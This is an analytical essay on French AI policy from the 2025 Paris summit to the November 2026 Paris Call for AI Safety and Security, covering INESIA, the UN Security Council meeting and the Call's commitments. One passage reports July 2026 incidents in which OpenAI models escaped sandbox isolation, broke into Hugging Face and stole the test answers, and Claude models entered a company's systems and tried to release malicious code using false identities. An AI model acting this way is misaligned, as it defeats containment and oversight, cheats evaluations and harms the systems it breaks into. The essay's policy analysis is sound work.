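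Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, gave the details at a foreign affairs committee hearing on 18 March. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), the total was for computing infrastructure. It included €50 billion from a partnership with the United Arab Emirates, along with projects by the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. Together they would need three to four gigawatts of power. These were commitments by private companies for the coming years, not money that the French state had spent or promised.

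Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that private pledges did not amount to a strategy for sovereignty, and that the Emirati fund was also backing Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. Chappaz replied that France should not focus on who was paying, because without computing power there would be no models. The summit's new public-interest foundation, Current AI, started with €400 million.

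Macron's speech was mostly about speed. He said France had spare nuclear electricity, so investors could "plug, baby, plug". He promised to build data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with simplified procedures and a firm timetable, and told the audience, "Let's rush". He left regulation for the leaders' meeting the next day and did not mention catastrophic risk. This is unsurprising in a speech to investors, but he also used the speech to explain the summit's purpose.

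### The critics and the French replies

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, argued that the science pointed to major risks on a timescale that called for much more serious attention from leaders, and that the summit had missed its chance. The report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts, grew out of the Bletchley summit and came out in January 2025. Ministers in Seoul had said they looked forward to its publication before the French meeting.

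The statement supports his claim. The signatories named science as one of their three main principles and supported a future UN scientific panel, but they did not mention the report that had just appeared. Bouverot did not discuss the report when she addressed the deputies a week after its publication, nor did Macron in his speech to investors or Chappaz in March. A French official could have replied that leaders should wait for firmer evidence on loss of control, since the report recorded sharp disagreement among experts about how likely it was. That reply would have been weaker for other dangers the report covered, such as AI-aided cyber attacks, for which there was stronger evidence.

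Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, mainly because he thought that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He argued that, on that schedule, governments had to treat security risks, economic disruption and the need for democracies to stay ahead more urgently at the next summit. Anthropic, as an American AI company, would benefit from efforts to keep democracies ahead, but that doesn't make him wrong about the pace of progress. If he was right, putting off the hardest subject until the next annual meeting uses up much of the time available to deal with it.

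Macron agreed that time was short, but he meant the time available to build AI. On 11 February he drew three messages from the summit, as reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*: it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, the world must build trust, and international governance mattered. This answers critics who think France is ignoring AI, but not Amodei's point that oversight has to keep up with the technology, which is harder when AI is built faster.

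Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued more broadly that the Paris summit had undone the work of the Bletchley summit. Before the leaders met, when a draft of the statement was already public, cafetech wrote that it could mark a major step backwards, "or an advance, for some".

Chappaz came closest to a direct answer. At the March hearing she said that although the event was not called a "Safety summit" like its predecessors, it had made "sécurité" central. She was replying to a question about terrorism and organised crime, so she was probably thinking more of attackers than of misaligned systems. But she also cited French work with the international network of AI safety institutes, and INESIA, which the government had set up shortly before the summit. "Undone" is too strong, since France kept up its technical cooperation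 on safety and the statement commends the earlier meetings.

Her claim about the summit is much weaker. One short paragraph on trust and safety, in a text mostly about access, work and sustainability, does not put safety at the heart of the summit. She also told the deputies that a joint declaration signed there was meant to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive areas, but the summit statement contains no such provision. She said nothing about thresholds or the duties of frontier developers, on which the summit clearly retreated from what was agreed in Seoul. She repeated the French argument from the AI Act negotiations that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, which again fails to address loss of control.

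Macron defended regulation in principle at the summit, although some thought he had adopted the American position. "We need these rules for AI to move forward", he said, in a remark the BBC contrasted with Vance's. DW reported that he called for less red tape while still arguing for "trustworthy AI". However, he was not defending rules aimed at catastrophic risk, and the day before he had told investors that Europe would simplify its regulations.

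The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, compared the summit's results with the priorities that citizens and experts had put forward in a consultation beforehand, and found that the summit fell short. This criticism is harder to dismiss as science fiction because it does not depend on anyone's view of extinction risk. The French could fairly point to Current AI and the coalition on sustainable AI as concrete results, but they had less to show on accountability for the companies that build the most powerful systems.

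### The case for moving on from existential risk

Some observers thought the French had improved the summit series. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the declaration as a "welcome shift away" from safety rhetoric focused on existential threats. The institute valued the attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and especially the future of work, and suggested that the American and British refusals to sign mattered more than the text. This view has support, since biased systems and lost jobs were already affecting people in 2025, and many of the governments in Paris had workers and power grids to worry about but no frontier developers to supervise.

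In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomes the turn away from safety for nearly the opposite reason. It praises Vance for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation, which would include much of what the Oxford institute wanted governments to do about present harms.

The Oxford argument justifies widening the agenda, but not dropping the most serious risks from it. The Bletchley and Seoul texts had covered these risks alongside broader issues.

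## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, the French government inaugurated INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and one of the institute's members, gave its two aims as national security and public trust. In November 2026, France asked other governments to commit to testing frontier models, and INESIA would have to do much of France's share of the testing.

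### What INESIA is and what it has published

INESIA pools researchers and engineers from LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a state team of experts on digital regulation. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. The SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, steers INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

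At first, ministers talked mostly about trust. Clara Chappaz said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", Indiplomacy reported. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents INESIA as part of an effort to "tame" AI, alongside public discussions in "AI cafés". On this view, testing supports adoption because people will not use AI systems they do not trust.

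The emphasis had changed by 7 December 2026, when INESIA held a research day. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes all the work presented there as a way to adapt the state's response to AI's risks for national security. It covered four areas:

- how far models can contribute to a cyber attack;
- AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own;
- how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models give away;
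- how models respond to competing narratives in public debate.

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the first of these. Its starting point is that advanced models can analyse source code and carry out complex technical tasks, abilities that could also help defenders find weaknesses quickly.

Loss of control is not one of the four headings. It would fit best under the work on agents, since a model has to act on its own before it can escape anyone's control. But ANSSI describes that work in exactly the same words as the work on cyber attacks, which may be an editing error. In 2027 the institute plans to improve evaluation methods, develop French expertise in attacking models to find their faults, follow up on the diagnosis of incidents, and cooperate more closely with its foreign counterparts.

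Neither LNE nor ANSSI gives a budget for the institute. The closest available figure is €13.5 million for a research programme on AI evaluation that Inria launched in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme funds research on the safety and reliability of AI systems with money from France 2030, the state's investment plan. Its budget is close to the €15 million that the AI Commission had wanted for evaluation in 2024.

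ANSSI lists INESIA's tasks as studying advanced AI, developing tests, helping to apply regulation and limiting large-scale risks. The list includes no power to demand access to a model or hold back its release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, so INESIA can supply evidence to a regulator but cannot regulate these developers itself.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the Security Council

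France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the Paris Call later listed the group's AI meeting at Evian among the efforts that had laid the groundwork, without citing any decision taken there. It also mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's earlier work on a code of conduct for AI developers, in equally general terms.

French officials themselves pointed to events in July. In his article for *Le Grand Continent*, Jean-Noël Barrot, by then foreign minister, described two sets of "particularly serious" accidents. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got round the protections meant to isolate them from the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models, and stole the answers to the exercise they had to solve. Separately, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which were also not supposed to have internet access, entered a company's systems without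 authorisation and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities.

Both cases were failures of containment rather than loss of control in the full sense, because nothing in Barrot's account suggests that the companies could not stop their models. They are awkward for the position France took in the AI Act negotiations, when it argued that the risk lay in a model's applications. According to Barrot, the OpenAI models were working on a test, and no customer had yet applied them to anything. He concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they are then "a very real threat". In 2023, as digital minister, he had called the European Parliament's proposed rules for such models excessive.

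France had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and held its presidency in September, so Barrot could put the matter on the agenda. Another group of countries acted two days before the meeting. On 21 September, the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, issued a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, supervision and control. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, the leaders of more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and South Africa, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluations and more openness from companies. They also proposed examining an international supervision mechanism that would define common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

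This is almost certainly the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris signatories credited seven weeks later. France did not sign it at launch, nor did Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States or China. Le Monde Informatique cautioned that not signing is different from opposing, and noted that Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had not commented. France may have wanted to keep attention on its own meeting, but no French official gave that reason.

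Barrot summoned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face to the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Altman attended in person and the other two by video. The company heads told the Council that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security. Amodei also said that badly managed AI could be a risk "for humanity as a whole", as the French site Developpez.com reported in *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*. France had thus used its presidency to bring before the UN's most powerful body a worry that its own AI Commission had called hypothetical. Barrot himself made a narrower case, based on what models had already done. He warned that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident, and called the meeting the first step in a slow but "irreversible" effort at international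 regulation.

On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. The president holds these meetings with senior ministers and security chiefs behind closed doors, so little is public about what they decided. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, contrasted the meeting with the slow progress of the cybersecurity law on which companies' security obligations depended. The National Assembly had still not debated it in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

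### Why the French government acted

Officials gave two reasons in public, both based on events. Barrot cited the July incidents. Macron, after the November meeting, said AI was advancing very fast and that "we have already seen" it bring real risks to collective security. Neither said the AI Commission had been wrong in 2024 or that the safety researchers had been right.

Journalists have suggested another motive. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes a country far behind the United States and China in building models that is seeking influence in AI safety instead, using INESIA's expertise to establish its credibility. This motive is plausible and fits a government that had spent 2025 trying to raise France's international profile in AI. It better explains why Paris wanted to host the meeting than why the text had the content it did, since France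 could have sought influence through standards for privacy or energy use.

The timing favours the official explanation, at least for the speed of the change. The incidents in July were followed by the Security Council in September, the defence council in October and a declaration in November. But that explanation cannot account for everything, because INESIA was already 17 months old when the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and French ministers had signed a text in Seoul in 2024 that mentioned misalignment.

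### First commitment: common evaluation

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, in person or by video. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described the planned meeting as a gathering of European practitioners and researchers. The meeting ended with a declaration by governments and companies.

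The full text, on the Government of the Netherlands website, opens with the benefits of AI and gives its purpose as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". It therefore repeats the argument from trust that ministers had used for INESIA. It refers to "large-scale damages", "cascading systemic risks" and "serious harm", but does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", the last of which had appeared in the Bletchley Declaration.

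In the Call's first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promised to build a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. France drafted the text as host, and its president signed it.

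Without common methods, two institutes can test the same model and reach different results. The developer can then quote the more favourable one, and a small country without its own institute cannot tell which to believe. The signatories therefore agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. However, they will publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and the text does not say who decides what is sensitive. The repository "could" include test protocols and stress-test results. The framework does not exist yet, and the text sets no deadline for it.

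### Second commitment: accountability and the off switch

The strongest sentence in the Call, under accountability, is "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". National authorities would set or recognise these standards, oversee developers throughout a model's life, and also rely on independent evaluators. Because the commitment depends on those authorities, a country that has set no standards can keep it without doing anything.

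Developers also committed to put in place fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This commitment addresses the central problem in the July incidents. A dangerous model would first exist on its developer's own servers, where rules that apply only to finished products do not cover it. This clause is the hardest part of the Call to reconcile with France's position in the AI Act negotiations.

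The developers' commitment to have a switch has two gaps. The phrase "within their control" excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, and several signatories, including Mistral AI, release such models. The commitment also doesn't say what would oblige developers to use the switch.

The promise on outside testing is so heavily qualified that it commits developers to little. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to let in few outside evaluators could argue that it already complies.

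Other passages contain acknowledgements more than duties. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits an open model's files so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but want to preserve the benefits of open release. They also "recognize" the importance of internal testing and of protecting their own researchers who report problems. Policymakers recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible after large-scale damage, including across borders, partly to protect those affected and partly to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

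### Third commitment: incidents and whistleblowers

Barrot had complained that governments knew only about the incidents reported to them. The third commitment tentatively addresses this problem. The signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents". The second term is useful because it names events like those of July, which an ordinary cybersecurity report might record as a break-in without noting that a model had carried it out on its own initiative.

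The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" but did not create a reporting duty. They will only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

The promise on whistleblowers is firmer. Policymakers committed to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others with "reasonable grounds" can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This could matter more than incident reporting, because an employee may see a problem that a company would prefer not to classify as one.

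The three commitments set no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. At Seoul, ministers had at least planned to develop proposals for thresholds. The Paris Call cites the companies' promises from Seoul as groundwork but does not take up the governments' own unfinished task of proposing thresholds.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The lists of endorsers changed as governments and companies joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It describes the text as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch page of 10 November lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, though press reports that evening still listed six.

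Nine companies are on both the Canadian and Dutch lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list without explanation. In the Dutch version of the text and the one published by the Élysée, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification.

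Britain signed the call after refusing to sign the 2025 summit statement, partly because it thought that statement neglected national security. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain then said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 plan matters because the Paris text sets no follow-up meeting.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and Spain are on neither list, though both had joined the Finnish declaration. The Call therefore covers two of the companies whose models had caused the alarm, but not their home government or some of their largest competitors. A developer that slows down to test more carefully has no assurance that those rivals will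 do the same.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French safety non-profit, said that it does, Stanciuc reported. The wording supports the charge, since a company that ignored the Call entirely would face no consequence under the Call itself. Pause IA wanted something much stronger, an international treaty to stop the AI race. To demand one, it called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, according to *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026). The route was apt, since American and Chinese signatures had been missing from the Call five days earlier.

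Other safety organisations signed the Call. The Prime Minister of Canada lists four civil-society signatories: LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation; SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management; AI Safety Connect; and the foreign policy institute Ifri. Bengio's support is significant because he had said that the 2025 summit missed its chance. He and the other signatories may agree with CeSIA about the text's weaknesses but prefer it to the 2025 statement because it names loss of control, which the earlier statement left out.

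In support of the text, Macron argued that everyone now shared the same diagnosis and had to act together, and he spoke of security "guaranteed by everyone's commitment". He said participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent public evaluation, faster sharing of alerts and responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the same three.

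That guarantee is the weak point. Barrot had already said that the July accidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure, so more promises from the same companies offer little protection. France's best reply is that binding rules first need common tests and agreed definitions, and that the Call starts work on both. This is a good reply if the work is done quickly, so the lack of deadlines is a more serious flaw than the lack of penalties.

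### December 2026: investment and the presidential race

Three weeks after the Call, Macron was again pushing for faster AI development. On 2 December the presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe can develop without depending on foreign suppliers. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls the initiative historic. On the same day the presidency published a second "Paris call", for European technological leadership and competitiveness. Macron urged governments and companies to invest more to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models.

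A government can consistently want both more AI and safer AI, and the Paris Call presents safety as the basis for adoption. The two aims conflict when testing takes months and competitors will not wait. French officials have not said which aim should take priority in that case.

The candidates for the 2027 presidential election have mostly argued about issues other than catastrophic risk. Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) describes broad agreement that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval from AI, and disagreement over how to achieve technological sovereignty and what part Europe should play. Catastrophic risk is not among the points of agreement or dispute in that summary. The AI Commission raised the same themes in 2024. Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so one of these candidates will decide how much of the Paris Call France carries out.
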